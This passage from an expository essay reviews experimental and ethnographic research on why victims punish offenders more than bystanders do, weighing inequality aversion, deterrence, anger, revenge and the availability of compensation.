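The amounts of money make the result even harder to explain by relative payoffs. The experimenters gave victims and bystanders five units each for punishing. After a 10–0 outcome, both were therefore five units behind Anna, so Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts no gap in their punishment. After an even outcome, the victim held ten units, while Anna and the bystander held five each. Neither the victim nor the bystander was behind Anna, yet the victims' extra harshness did not detectably shrink. It was also not concentrated on the 10–0 outcomes, as it should have been if victims had thought of the five extra units as a separate budget and compared only the shares.

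The gap didn't depend much on Anna's behaviour either. Role did not interact with intention or outcome, which suggests that, on average, victims punished more than bystanders even when Anna chose an even split and the dice carried it out. That part of the difference can't be a response to a norm violation. Victims reported feeling more in competition with Anna than bystanders did, and a competitive person may want to take money from a rival who has done nothing wrong.

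Hechler and Kessler also describe an experiment by Marczyk (2017) in which 75% of participants punished a choice that created inequality at their own expense. When the choice made someone else richer but took nothing from the participant, only 18% punished. Even when the choice produced equal outcomes, 47% punished if it came at their expense, compared with 14% if it did not. These figures somewhat overstate the importance of the loss, because the choices that caused one also involved unfair intentions. Still, as in the theft experiments, people punished much more when someone else gained at their expense.

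### Deterring future mistreatment

Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, argue that bystanders punish because someone who mistreats another person may mistreat them next. On their account, humans evolved in small groups, where you were likely to meet a wrongdoer again. Punishing him taught him not to try the same thing on you. People still feel the resulting impulse in an anonymous game, where punishing can't achieve anything, much as people who use contraception still feel sexual desire.

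This is a claim about why the impulse to punish evolved, so a punisher need not be thinking about her own safety. But it predicts that she will use the dictator's behaviour towards others to judge how he would treat her, and that she will stop doing so once she has better information.

In the first of two experiments, dictators could divide $10 with a recipient, and a bystander had $5 to use for punishing the dictator. Dictators also made a series of choices between money for themselves and a fixed sum, such as $20, for either the recipient or the bystander. These choices measured how much they would give up for each. Bystanders guessed the dictators' choices and earned 25 cents for each correct guess. All 119 participants whose data survived made decisions as both dictator and bystander before learning which role would count.

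When the dictator gave nothing, 55% of bystanders punished him. Dictators who gave less also tended to value the bystander less (a correlation of 0.43). Bystanders assumed this link, and their guesses about how much the dictator valued them were practically the same as their guesses about how much he valued the recipient. They punished more when they thought he valued them less, but also when they thought he valued the recipient less. Because the two guesses were so similar, this experiment can't show whether bystanders were protecting themselves or objecting to the recipient's treatment.

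The second experiment separated the two. Each dictator divided a separate dollar with each of three people, giving each of them either 10 or 50 cents. One of the three knew only how he had treated one other person, another knew only how he had treated two others, and the third knew how he had treated her and one other person. Krasnow and colleagues analysed data from 395 participants.

People who knew only how a dictator had treated others punished him more if he had been stingy. In the condition with two recipients, stinginess toward either one clearly increased punishment, and it didn't matter which. People who also knew how they themselves had been treated responded mainly to that. Their own treatment explained about 19% of the variation in punishment. The other person's treatment explained less than 3%, and its effect was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11).

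Krasnow and colleagues conclude that once people know how a dictator treats them, they ignore how he treats others. If people punished to uphold a norm for everybody's benefit, they argue, mistreatment of others should provoke them as much as mistreatment of themselves. They also use the result against the theory that bystanders punish to show others that they are fair. People whom the dictator had treated well could have shown this by punishing him for cheating a stranger, but few did.

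A simpler possible explanation does not require the recipient to predict how the dictator will treat her in future. Someone who receives 10 cents instead of 50 has lost 40 cents, and may punish the dictator in revenge. Someone who receives 50 cents has just had a favour from him, and may not want to fine him in return. The people in this condition were also never bystanders in the ordinary sense, since the dictator had decided what they would get. And an effect with a *p*-value of 0.11 might be small rather than zero, which would be consistent with the view that people enforce norms but mind their own losses more.

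Deterrence also has some difficulty explaining the gap. The bystanders in the first experiment assumed that a dictator who cheated a stranger would value them just as little. If so, they had about as much future mistreatment to prevent as the stranger did, and should have been about as keen to punish. Deterrence can explain a large gap only if people find being cheated much more convincing evidence of future mistreatment than seeing someone else cheated. That is plausible, but experimenters would need to measure how much each experience changes people's expectations and check whether the difference is big enough to explain the gap.

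A conscious wish to deter the offender is easier to rule out. Hechler and Kessler told participants that Anna would never learn about the opportunity to punish her, yet 57% of victims and 44% of bystanders punished her at least once. Anna couldn't learn a lesson from a penalty she didn't recognise as one. The evolutionary version is compatible with this result because it allows for people to feel the impulse to punish even when punishing brings them no benefit. For the same reason, one-shot games can't easily refute it.

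### A stake in the victim's welfare

Outside the laboratory, bystanders often know one of the people involved. In *Aiding Peace, Abetting Violence*, Phillips and Cooney (2005) studied violent criminals and found virtually no punishment on behalf of strangers, but a substantial amount on behalf of friends, relatives and fellow gang members.

This contrast suggests that the ordinary punishment gap may be mostly between people who have a connection to the victim and people who don't. A mother whose child has been robbed isn't a mere bystander if she regards the loss as hers. On this view, a bystander's willingness to punish should rise with how much she cares about the victim, from almost none for a stranger to nearly the victim's own level for a close relative.

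But intervening in a fight differs from punishing a norm violation. A gang member who joins in on his friend's side may not know or care who started it, and sometimes he'll be helping the offender. Ties also bring obligations, and someone who stands by while his friends are attacked can expect trouble from them afterwards. Confronting a violent stranger is far more dangerous than giving up a few points in a game, which is probably one reason punishment on behalf of strangers is much more common in the laboratory. Phillips and Cooney's findings show that ties predict intervention, but not whether people intervene out of concern for the victim's welfare.

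In the games, the victim is anonymous and punishment doesn't help her, so a bystander who cared only about her welfare would keep the money. Hechler and Kessler asked participants how concerned they were about the recipient's outcome, and bystanders' answers did not significantly predict punishment. Caring about the victim could still matter by making a bystander angry on her behalf, as it seems to when the victim is a friend.

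### The case for a norm-enforcing motive

Many economists draw the opposite conclusion from anonymous games that people play only once. Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter argue in *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms* (2002) that people who pay to punish unfairness towards a third person show "strong reciprocity", a willingness to enforce norms even when they get nothing back. They hold that the leading evolutionary explanations of cooperation can't account for this. The punisher isn't protecting a relative (kin selection), nobody will return the favour (reciprocal altruism), and there is no audience to impress (indirect reciprocity and costly signalling). They think it fits better with cultural evolution, in which groups that enforce their norms outcompete groups that don't. In a later review, *Social norms and human cooperation*, Fehr and Fischbacher conclude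 that non-selfish motives largely drive the sanctions that uphold norms.

The argument is strong against calculated self-interest, since a bystander who understands the game knows that punishing brings her no reward. According to *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas*, psychology researchers have usually made a similar inference, taking punishment in single-round games as evidence of retribution because there is no later round in which to deter anyone.

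The inference is weaker against Krasnow and colleagues, who agree that the punisher gains nothing in the game and dispute only what the impulse to punish evolved to do. They add that a mechanism for disciplining strangers one will never see again could hardly have evolved among people who seldom met any. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about the human past, and experiments with deduction points provide only indirect evidence about that. The two sides do make different predictions about someone who has been treated well by the dictator but sees him cheat another person. A cleaner test would have a neutral party pay her the 50 cents instead of the dictator, so that she owed the dictator nothing.

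Even if bystanders punish to enforce norms, that motive doesn't explain why victims punish more, since victims may also want to retaliate. Suppose that bystanders' 0.207 deduction points for each point withheld measure norm enforcement, and that victims enforce the norm just as strongly. Then victims' other 0.247 points, more than half of what they spend, come from having been cheated in person. Relative payoffs may explain some of this, since victims in the theft experiments punished more when they had ended up with less than the thief. But victims also punished thieves who were still poorer than they were, and some paid for punishment that couldn't narrow the difference in payoffs.

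## Is the victim's anger what makes the difference?

Victims may punish more than bystanders only because they are angrier. On this account, the victim and the bystander agree that the act was wrong, but the victim gets angrier because it hurt her. The angrier someone is, the more she will give up to hurt the offender. Victims would therefore spend more on punishment even if they didn't mind being poorer than the offender and would never meet him again.

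The account could fail at any of these steps. Victims might judge the act more harshly than bystanders, in which case the gap might have nothing to do with anger. Or victims might be angrier but spend no more on punishment because of it. The account also implies that a bystander who becomes as angry as the victim, for whatever reason, should punish about as hard.

### Three kinds of anger

Suppose the customer who got change for a ten instead of a twenty has her sister with her. The customer is angry because she has lost money, and her sister is angry because someone she cares about has lost money. If the stranger behind them is angry too, it is presumably because they think traders shouldn't cheat people. Batson and colleagues (2007), in *Anger at unfairness*, call these personal anger, empathic anger and moral outrage. Moral outrage is anger at the breach of a moral standard, so it shouldn't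 depend on who the victim is.

The customer may well feel both outrage and personal anger, and it is hard to tell how much of each. A bystander with no tie to the victim is an easier case, because outrage is the only one of the three she has reason to feel. Batson and colleagues found little sign of it. People became angry when they were treated unfairly themselves, but bystanders did so only if the experimenters had led them to empathise with the victim.

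This suggests that much apparent moral outrage is anger on behalf of someone we have come to care about. But the unfairness in a psychology experiment has to be fairly mild, and mild unfairness may annoy the person who suffers it without outraging anyone else. We can't conclude from this that people never feel outrage at serious wrongs done to strangers.

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson drew a related distinction between resentment and indignation. For Strawson, resentment is a person's reaction to others' ill will or indifference towards them. Harm alone doesn't produce it. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. Indignation is the reaction to ill will towards somebody else, when your own interests and dignity are not at stake.

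Strawson thought that victims can feel indignation on their own account as well as resentment, and that indignation is a moral attitude because people can also feel it on behalf of others. He thought that resentment of injuries to oneself and indignation at injuries to others normally go together, and described someone who felt only the first as a kind of moral solipsist. These claims leave open how strong each feeling is. A person could be capable of both and still feel resentment far more keenly, which is all that the anger account requires.

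Carpenter and Matthews use similar terms to describe punishment in their public goods game. They attribute victims' punishment to anger, and they look for indignation in bystanders who can't expect a favour in return. Few of these bystanders punished.

### Bystanders who did not get angry

Few experiments have used real events to measure anger and punishment in both victims and bystanders. Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013) did so in *Do humans really punish altruistically?* They told 315 students at the University of Miami that they were playing over a network with two other people, who were really a computer program. All three players started with $5. One player, the dictator, could give money to another, the recipient, or take money from her. He took either nothing or $4, and taking $4 left him with $9 and her with $1. The student was either the recipient or a bystander, who kept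 her own $5 whatever happened.

Students then reported how they felt about the other two players. In the next round everyone had a fresh $5, and the student could give money to the former dictator, do nothing, or destroy some of his money by paying 25 cents per dollar destroyed. The third player was absent from this round, so a bystander could not punish to impress the victim. The instructions never used the word "punishment".

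Of the 61 victims of theft, 21 (34%) paid to take money from the dictator, compared with 11 of the 65 bystanders (17%). Thirteen victims but only two bystanders took at least $4, enough to wipe out the dictator's gain. The bystanders' punishment was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Anger followed the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 5, victims of theft averaged 1.28, compared with 0.42 for recipients who had lost nothing. Bystanders averaged 0.53 if they had seen a theft and 0.41 if they had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. A word-recognition task, which used reaction times instead of asking people how they felt, gave the same result.

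Victims and bystanders did not differ in how unfair or morally wrong they thought the dictator had been. This is probably the experiment's best evidence for the anger account, because it rules out the simplest alternative, that bystanders punished less because they saw the violation as less serious. Most bystanders were not angry enough to pay for punishment.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the few bystanders who punished did so out of envy. Bystanders who saw the dictator walk away with $9 were more envious than those who saw a fair outcome. But the evidence that envy led them to punish is weaker. In an additional group, 45 bystanders started with $9, the same amount the dictator ended up with. They were less envious than bystanders who started with $5, but they did not punish significantly less. Anger and envy are also hard to separate statistically, because students who reported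 one tended to report the other (a correlation of 0.64), and those who reported both may just have disliked the dictator.

This experiment didn't vary how angry victims were, so it can't show that anger caused the punishment. Ultimatum games provide some evidence that it does. Xiao and Houser (2005) found that responders rejected fewer unfair offers when they could send the proposer a written message. If writing an angry note can replace punishment, at least some punishment is probably a way of expressing anger. But those responders were all victims, so the study can't compare victims with bystanders. Most of the victims in Miami did not punish at all, and their average anger was only about a quarter of the way up the scale.

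### Do the standard games ask for punishment?

About 60% of the bystanders in Fehr and Fischbacher's three-player dictator game punished, compared with 17% in Miami. Pedersen and colleagues think standard games prompt bystanders to punish. A bystander can only punish or do nothing, so she may conclude that punishing is her job, and any mistake she makes counts as punishment. The victim will also see what she did. The strategy method shows her increasingly unfair transfers, which suggests that her penalties should increase too. It also makes her predict how she will feel about a transfer that hasn't happened yet.

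Mistakes can't explain much of the bystanders' punishment, because Fehr and Fischbacher's bystanders spent almost nothing on punishing dictators who shared equally. The lack of an alternative to punishment may matter more. When Almenberg and colleagues let bystanders reward dictators as well as punish them, the bystanders still punished those who gave nothing, but only a little. An audience clearly matters. Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien found in *Audience effects on moralistic punishment* that bystanders spend more on punishment when they know that others will learn of it.

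To test whether people mispredict their reactions, Pedersen and colleagues described the theft game to 538 people online and to 394 Miami students, and asked them to imagine playing it. The table compares their predictions with what happened in the real game, when the dictator took $4:

| | Victims who took $4 or more | Bystanders who took $4 or more | Victims' anger (0–5) | Bystanders' anger (0–5) |
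| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real game, students | 21% | 3% | 1.28 | 0.53 |
| Imagined game, online | 21% | 16% | 2.04 | 1.59 |
| Imagined game, students | 9% | 6% | 1.44 | 1.43 |

Consistent with the charge, the online participants were right about victims and greatly overestimated how many bystanders would punish heavily. But the players in the real game were students, and the students who imagined being bystanders were close (5 of 85 said they would take at least $4, and 2 of 65 actually did). The students were more wrong about victims, who took revenge more than twice as often as the students predicted. In the fairest comparison, then, the gap between victims and bystanders disappears from the imagined game mainly because people underestimate how harshly they would retaliate.

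The predictions about anger cast more doubt on earlier work. Both groups thought that a bystander would be nearly three times as angry as real bystanders were, and Fehr and Fischbacher's evidence that bystanders feel anger came from imagined scenarios like these. It is less clear that the strategy method inflates punishment itself, because Jordan and colleagues did not find this effect for bystanders.

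Even if standard games inflate punishment by bystanders, the gap between victims' and bystanders' punishment is still real. In Fehr and Fischbacher's matched experiments, victims faced the same prompts as bystanders. If those prompts raise punishment equally in both roles, the gap doesn't change. If they raise it more among bystanders, who have less reason of their own to punish, the true gap is wider than the measured one.

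### Insults instead of theft

Pedersen, McAuliffe and McCullough (2018) tried to remove the prompts altogether in *The unresponsive avenger*. They ran five experiments and pooled the results. The experiments used a method from aggression research, in which a stranger insults someone and the participant later gets a chance to hurt the insulter. The participant was either the target of the insult or a witness to it, and in some experiments the target was the participant's friend.

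Targets of an insult became angry and punished the insulter. People who saw a friend insulted did the same, though less strongly. When the target was a stranger, witnesses became slightly angry but generally did not punish.

The anger account predicts the friends' reactions, since friends have a stake in the victim's welfare. It has more trouble explaining the strangers' reactions. In Miami, bystanders to a theft were no angrier than anyone else, so it isn't surprising that they kept their money. Here the strangers were somewhat angry and still held back. Perhaps people act on anger only when it is fairly strong, or perhaps anger on behalf of a stranger doesn't lead to punishment the way personal anger does.

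In one of the five experiments, witnesses did punish on behalf of a stranger. Pedersen, McAuliffe and McCullough suggest that these participants wanted to avoid being judged for standing by. That fits what Kurzban and colleagues found about audiences, but the explanation was offered after the fact. The exception is also a reason not to treat bystanders' inaction as universal.

An insult may also be the wrong kind of violation to study. Fehr and Fischbacher were interested in norms of sharing and cooperation, which benefit everybody if people follow them. Rudeness to one person usually matters less to everyone else, and a witness can't always tell whether the target deserved it. People who ignore an insult to a stranger might still object to a cheat. This is a fair objection to generalising from the 2018 experiments, but it doesn't apply to the theft game. Taking $4 of someone's $5 plainly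 breaches a norm about fair division, and the bystanders agreed that it was unfair, but very few of them did much about it.

### Reluctant bystanders

Some people who say they will punish would rather not. Kriss, Weber and Xiao (2015), in *Turning a blind eye, but not the other cheek*, let such people avoid punishing without admitting it. Participants first chose whether to punish, then rolled a die in private and reported the result. The punishment went ahead only if they reported an even number. The experimenters could not tell whether any one person lied, but about half of any large group should roll an even number, so a group that reports far more or far fewer must include some liars.

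Among bystanders who had committed to punish, only 21.7% reported an even roll. If half of them actually rolled an even number, at least 57% of those who did must have lied to avoid punishing. Victims reported even rolls more often than expected by chance, so some of them seem to have lied in order to spend money on punishment, whereas people usually lie about dice rolls to gain money.

This difference is in motive, which the amount of punishment doesn't reveal. A bystander who hoped something would prevent the punishment and a victim who looked forward to it could each enter five deduction points. As a rough illustration, if the same proportion of Fehr and Fischbacher's bystanders had wanted a way out and found one, the share who punished would have fallen from 60% to about 26%, not far above the 17% in Miami.

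Bystanders could sincerely believe in the norm and still be reluctant to punish, just as many people who use excuses to avoid giving to charity still think that giving is right. Kriss and colleagues designed the experiment with that comparison in mind. Bystanders treated punishment like a donation, as something they ought to do but would rather avoid. Victims wanted to punish, as one would expect of angry people, but the die rolls can't establish that anger was the reason.

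### Revenge when the money is the same

In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr separated the effect of being wronged from the effect of being poorer. Their punishers were 111 men in Zurich. In each game, the punisher and a second investor each had 5 Swiss francs, which they could entrust to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied whatever the investors sent by a number from two to six, and each investor then got back nothing, a quarter or half.

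The trustee decided how much to return to one of the two investors, and a computer decided for the other. If the trustee chose to return nothing to the punisher, the punisher was his victim. If he chose to return nothing to the other investor, the punisher was a bystander, though the computer might also return nothing to the punisher. Crockett and colleagues matched the payoffs in the two roles, so a bystander could end up with as little money as a victim and as far behind the trustee. The only difference was that the trustee had deliberately withheld the victim's money. This is close to Strawson's contrast between an injury done out of contempt and one done by accident.

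The punisher then received another 5 francs, and each franc spent on punishment took 2 from the trustee. Bystanders were less likely to punish than victims (by 0.81 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a large effect) and spent less on it (by 0.65, a medium effect). Since the payoffs were equal, neither the loss of money nor the dislike of being behind can explain the difference.

The experimenters also hid some of the punishments. In "open" games, the trustee would get a letter telling him whether the punisher had punished him. In "hidden" games he would never find out, and he couldn't work it out from his earnings because he did not know how much money he had started with. This rules out deterrence, as the secrecy did in Hechler and Kessler's experiment. In a third set of games the computer decided everything, so the trustee had done nothing wrong. Each motive predicts extra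 punishment for returning nothing, as opposed to half, in a different set of games:

| Motive | Trustee decides, open | Trustee decides, hidden | Computer decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterrence | Yes | No | No |
| Revenge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dislike of unequal payoffs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both victims and bystanders punished unfair trustees more than fair ones even when the punishment was hidden, though for bystanders the effect on spending was borderline (*p* = 0.052). Both also punished more when the trustee would learn of it, and the increase was about the same for each. Victims and bystanders differed in how much they sought revenge. Victims spent significantly more than bystanders when the trustee had deliberately returned nothing and would never know about the punishment, but not when the computer had returned nothing.

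So being wronged in person seems to increase the desire to hurt the offender without increasing the desire to send him a message. This is good evidence for the anger account, although nobody measured anger. Asking the men about it might not have helped. On average, they rated revenge 1.75 out of 5 as a motive and deterrence 3.06. The deterrence ratings predicted behaviour (a correlation of 0.42), but the revenge ratings did not (0.02). People may not recognise that they want revenge, or may not like to admit it.

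The bystanders in Zurich were more vengeful than those in Miami. They punished deliberate unfairness to somebody else more than the same outcome from a computer, at least when the investor got nothing back, even though punishment could not deter anyone. Envy can't explain the difference, because the payoffs were the same. It looks like a small amount of real indignation. But each man played 54 games and only one counted for money, so the expected cost of punishing was low. Kriss and colleagues' results with bystanders suggest that some of this indignation might vanish if people had to pay every time.

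Brain imaging suggests the same answer but can't settle the question, because motives still have to be inferred from behaviour. A meta-analysis, *The emerging neuroscience of social punishment* (2020), found that punishing as a victim and punishing as a bystander both engage the anterior insula, which is associated with emotion, and part of the prefrontal cortex. Victims' punishment engaged the insula more, while bystanders' punishment engaged a region involved in thinking about what others know and want. In *Neurocognitive mechanisms of reactions to second- and third-party justice violations*, victims deciding how to respond also had more activity in the striatum, which is part of the brain's reward system. This activity could reflect the pleasure of revenge. However, Crockett and colleagues point out that the striatum also responds to unpleasant events and to rewards far in the future,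 so the activity could instead reflect satisfaction at having taught someone a lesson.

### Children who punish for others

Children will give up something of their own to punish on behalf of others, as they did in four studies listed in *Moral Duty and Equalisation Concerns Motivate Children’s Third-Party Punishment* (Arini, Wiggs and Kenward, 2021). This would be surprising if bystanders' punishment were mostly a response to prompts and audiences, because young children have had less time to learn what experimenters want. In one of the four studies, McAuliffe, Jordan and Warneken (2015) asked five- and six-year-olds to accept or reject a division of sweets between two absent children. Six-year-olds rejected selfish divisions more often than equal ones. They still rejected selfish divisions, though less often, when doing so meant giving up some of their own sweets.

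*Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026) takes such behaviour as evidence that bystanders punish out of moral commitment rather than self-interest. Evidence from children is useful because a six-year-old who gives up sweets to punish an unequal split between two children she will never meet is unlikely to be calculating how a reputation for fairness might benefit her.

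She may still want to please the adult running the experiment. Asking a child to accept or reject a division implicitly tells her that rejecting it is one of the things she is there to do, and Pedersen and colleagues object to this same feature in adult experiments. Arini and colleagues' own experiments have the same problem. They had 152 children aged 5 to 11 act as referees in a computer game and fine or ban players who were unfair or disloyal to their team. The children gave up nothing by punishing, and they knew that it was their job. But they did not punish more severely in front of an audience, which counts against the idea that they were showing off.

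Most of the children did not enjoy punishing, and those who believed the punishment was real were more likely to say so. Arini and colleagues conclude that the children were probably not seeking retribution. The children seem to have punished because they thought they should, or to prevent more bad behaviour. Arini and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which negative emotions did not appear to drive children's decisions to punish as bystanders.

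If that is right, the children are evidence that people punish on behalf of others without being angry. This counts against the view that all punishment comes from anger, but not against the claim that anger makes victims punish more than bystanders. A sense of duty could account for a modest amount of punishment in both roles, and anger could account for the extra punishment by victims. The children in Arini and colleagues' game were never victims, so the game did not measure how large that extra amount is.

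### A mechanism and its function

Whether anger and self-interest compete as explanations of why victims punish more depends on which kind of self-interest is meant. The deterrence theory of Krasnow and colleagues is about what the impulse to punish is for, and anger may be how that impulse works. The two explanations would then be compatible, just as people eat because they are hungry, and hunger exists because animals that felt it were more likely to survive.

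The size of the punishments in Miami fits this view. Pedersen and colleagues point out that a punishment can deter a thief only if it takes away at least what he gained. Most of the victims who punished took at least that much, but few of the bystanders did. An angry victim doesn't need to work this out, because she will want to take a lot anyway.

This doesn't prove that anger evolved to protect the person who feels it. A penalty that cancels the offender's gain would work just as well for upholding a norm for the whole group, the function proposed by what Krasnow and colleagues call the social-benefits hypothesis. But they argue that, on this hypothesis, a theft should provoke bystanders as much as it provokes the victim, and the bystanders in Miami were much calmer. Defenders of the hypothesis could reply that groups can usually leave the matter to the victim, since she knows most about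 what happened and is already angry.

The idea that victims punish out of anger competes with the theory that people punish because they dislike being poorer than the offender. Both concern the punisher's motive at the time, but only the anger explanation predicts that victims will punish more than equally poor bystanders. The Zurich experiment tested this, and victims did punish more. Bone and Raihani found that dislike of inequality does motivate punishment, but it can't be the whole reason victims punish more than bystanders.

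## When do bystanders punish as much as victims, or more?

In most experiments that compare the two roles, a victim can either pay to punish the violator or let the matter go. Real victims can often get their money back instead. The customer who received change for a ten may care much more about the missing ten than about what happens to the trader. When experimenters offered victims compensation and also made punishment free, bystanders punished more than victims did.

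### Getting the money back

FeldmanHall, Sokol-Hessner and colleagues (2014), in *Fairness violations elicit greater punishment on behalf of another than for oneself*, adapted the ultimatum game. Player A proposed a division of $10, and player B chose one of five responses. B could simply reduce A's payout. The other four responses have these results when A proposes to keep $9:

| Response | A receives | B receives |
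| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | $9 | $1 |
| Split equally | $5 | $5 |
| Compensate | $9 | $9 |
| Reverse | $1 | $9 |

The last two responses both give B $9 and differ only in whether A loses $8. According to PsyPost's *Compensation and punishment* (2014), victims in the first experiments, which had more than 100 participants, most often chose to compensate themselves without taking the $8 from A, even after a 9–1 offer.

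In another experiment, player C chose on B's behalf, and the choice determined A's and B's pay but did not affect C's. C reversed the split significantly more often than victims had when choosing for themselves. The researchers then had more than 500 people decide in both roles. As victims, these people still strongly preferred compensation, but when they decided for somebody else, they switched to reversing the split, the harshest response to an unfair offer.

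This doesn't necessarily contradict Fehr and Fischbacher's finding that victims punished more than twice as steeply as bystanders, because their bystanders had to spend their own money to punish and C did not. Many bystanders seem to want offenders punished without wanting to pay for it, like those who apparently lied about a die roll to get out of punishing. They no longer have that reason to hold back when punishment is free.

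Compensation also changes the victim's position. In Fehr and Fischbacher's games, a cheated player couldn't recover her loss whatever she did. Here she can have $9, $4 more than an even split would have given her, so she no longer has a loss to avenge and isn't poorer than A. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, she should prefer compensation to reversal, because reversal puts her $8 ahead of A and people mildly dislike being ahead.

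C's choice is also hard to interpret, because reversing the split both punishes A and compensates B. Compensation alone requires the experimenter to add $8 to the original $10, while reversal keeps the total at $10 and takes B's extra money from A. Someone who thinks A ought to pay for the damage would choose reversal even if she had no particular wish to see A suffer. Similarly, most people would call it restitution when a court orders a thief to return what he stole, even though this leaves him poorer.

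When punishment costs something, victims punish more than bystanders in similar games. Society for Neuroscience's *How the Brain Responds to Injustice* (2018) describes an experiment by Mirre Stallen and colleagues in which one player could take chips from another. Participants were more willing to punish the taker as victims than as observers. *Neurocognitive mechanisms of reactions to second- and third-party justice violations* reports the same result from 38 people who played an adapted version of the game. In trials where the only choices were to pay for punishment or do nothing, victims punished more often than witnesses (by 0.47 standard deviations) and spent more (by 0.44). Witnesses could also pay to compensate the victim in some trials, and they did this about as often as they punished.

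In these experiments, victims punished more than bystanders when people had to pay to punish and victims could not be compensated, and less when punishment was free and victims could be compensated. None of the experiments varied the price of punishment and the option of compensation separately for both victims and bystanders, so it isn't clear which matters more.

### How much compensation is enough?

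In a follow-up, *Why we don't always punish* (Heffner and FeldmanHall, 2019) kept punishment free and varied the compensation. The 150 participants, recruited online, responded to divisions of a dollar that a computer had in fact set in advance. After a 90–10 offer, the participant could reverse the split, leaving A with 10 cents and herself with 90. Or she could let A keep his 90 cents and accept compensation that brought her own payout to between 10 and 90 cents. Each step up in compensation cut the odds of punishing by 60%. The share who punished fell by almost 50 percentage points from the lowest compensation to the highest.

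Most of this fall may have little to do with punishment, because someone who cared only about money would behave in much the same way. Reversing the split would pay a victim 90 cents, so a victim whose compensation brings her to 50 cents gives up 40 cents if she spares A. According to the fitted equation, a typical participant became as likely to spare A as to punish him only when her own payout reached about 88 cents, almost the point where sparing him cost her nothing.

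The same people also decided as third parties, and Heffner and FeldmanHall report a similar pattern. These decisions are more informative than their decisions as victims. If the third party's own pay did not depend on her choice, as in the 2014 experiments, she had no money to gain by punishing A when B's compensation was low. She seems to have punished partly to get B his money, and to have lost interest in punishing as B was compensated in another way. This supports interpreting the 2014 result as a desire for restitution.

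Another set of trials also removed the victim's financial motive. She received 90 cents whatever she chose, and decided only whether A should lose money. Victims mostly chose to take nothing from him, and they were not detectably more likely to punish when the penalty was 80 cents than when it was 10.

Victims still punished a good deal when they could compensate themselves without taking A's money. In a second experiment, 200 people set both payouts freely with sliders. On average they left A with about 50 cents however unfair the offer had been, so a player who had proposed to keep 90 cents lost about 40. That average could reflect most people taking a moderate amount, or some leaving A alone while others took nearly everything.

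### Sixty societies

Outside the laboratory, third parties also appear to punish more than victims in ethnographies, which are anthropologists' written descriptions of particular societies. For *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, by Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, eight people coded 3,961 passages from a database of ethnographies, covering 60 largely nonindustrial societies. They noted whether each passage described an offence and who punished it.

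They found evidence of punishment by victims in 2.9% of passages and by third parties in 36.9%. In another 6.0%, somebody was clearly punished but the coders could not tell by whom. Even if victims were the punishers in all of those, their total would be about 9%, a quarter of the third-party figure.

The difference is much smaller if one counts societies instead of passages. Garfield and colleagues treated a type of punishment as present in a society if at least two passages described it and two coders had independently agreed on each. By this standard, 94.1% of the societies had third-party punishment and 67.2% had punishment by victims, a ratio of 1.4 to one, compared with almost thirteen to one for passages. Punishment by victims is therefore widespread, but ethnographers seldom describe it.

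These figures are compatible with a large gap between victims' and bystanders' punishment in the games, where each violation has one victim and at most one bystander who can punish. In a village, dozens of people may hear about a theft. Suppose the victim has a 60% chance of punishing the thief and each of 20 neighbours has a 10% chance. If the neighbours decide independently, the chance that at least one punishes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Bystanders would then punish more thefts than victims would, although each neighbour is only a sixth as likely to punish as the victim.

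The study also counts institutions as third parties. It divides third-party punishment into punishment on behalf of relatives, friends or allies, and the wider community. The community category, which includes courts, councils and other official bodies, accounts for most third-party punishment and appears in 25.1% of passages. A chief who fines a thief is a third party in this sense, but he may be doing his job and may even keep the fine, unlike a stranger who gives up her own money to punish the dictator in a dictator game.

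Ethnographers are also more likely to write about a trial or a public shaming than about a woman who snaps at her brother for taking her knife. Some passages record what people said ought to happen to offenders rather than actual events, and people asked about their society's rules will tend to mention its official penalties. The definition of punishment is also broad, covering any response to an offence that leaves the offender worse off, including ridicule and gossip, and the coders recorded whether punishment occurred rather than how severe it was. So the passages can't show whether a victim or a single bystander punishes the same offence more harshly.

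Some of the variation between societies suggests that third parties take over punishment from victims. In societies with more specialised work and more political integration, punishment by victims was less common and punishment on behalf of the community was more common. Punishment on behalf of relatives was more common where kinship ties were stronger. A victim, however angry, has less need to punish a thief herself if a court will do it.

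### How many bystanders does it take?

Fewer than twenty bystanders may together punish a violator as much as the victim would. In Fehr and Fischbacher's matched dictator game, one bystander deducted about 0.62 points for each point the dictator kept. Two equally harsh bystanders would deduct 1.24, nearly as much as the 1.36 that a victim deducted.

If *n* bystanders each spend *b* deduction points per point withheld, withholding points becomes unprofitable when 3*nb* is greater than 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gained 10 points by exploiting a cooperator, and a lone bystander imposed a net penalty of 7.5 points for doing so. Two bystanders would therefore again be enough to make exploitation unprofitable.

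This assumes that bystanders punish as hard in company as they do alone, which is doubtful. Punishing a violator benefits everyone who relies on the norm, but only the punisher pays for it. Each bystander may hope that someone else will do it. If each of them reduces her punishment by a fraction *h*, the total falls to 3*nb*(1 − *h*), and one can work out how large *h* can be before violations pay again:

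| Number of bystanders | Dictator's loss per 10 points withheld | Most that each can hold back | Defector's net penalty (gain: 10) | Most that each can hold back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.2 | – | 7.5 | – |
| 2 | 12.4 | 19% | 15.0 | 33% |
| 3 | 18.6 | 46% | 22.5 | 56% |

The losses are what the violator would suffer if nobody left the punishment to others. In the dictator game, two bystanders deter greed only if they hardly rely on each other to punish. Three bystanders can rely on each other much more and still deter it.

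### Do bystanders leave it to each other?

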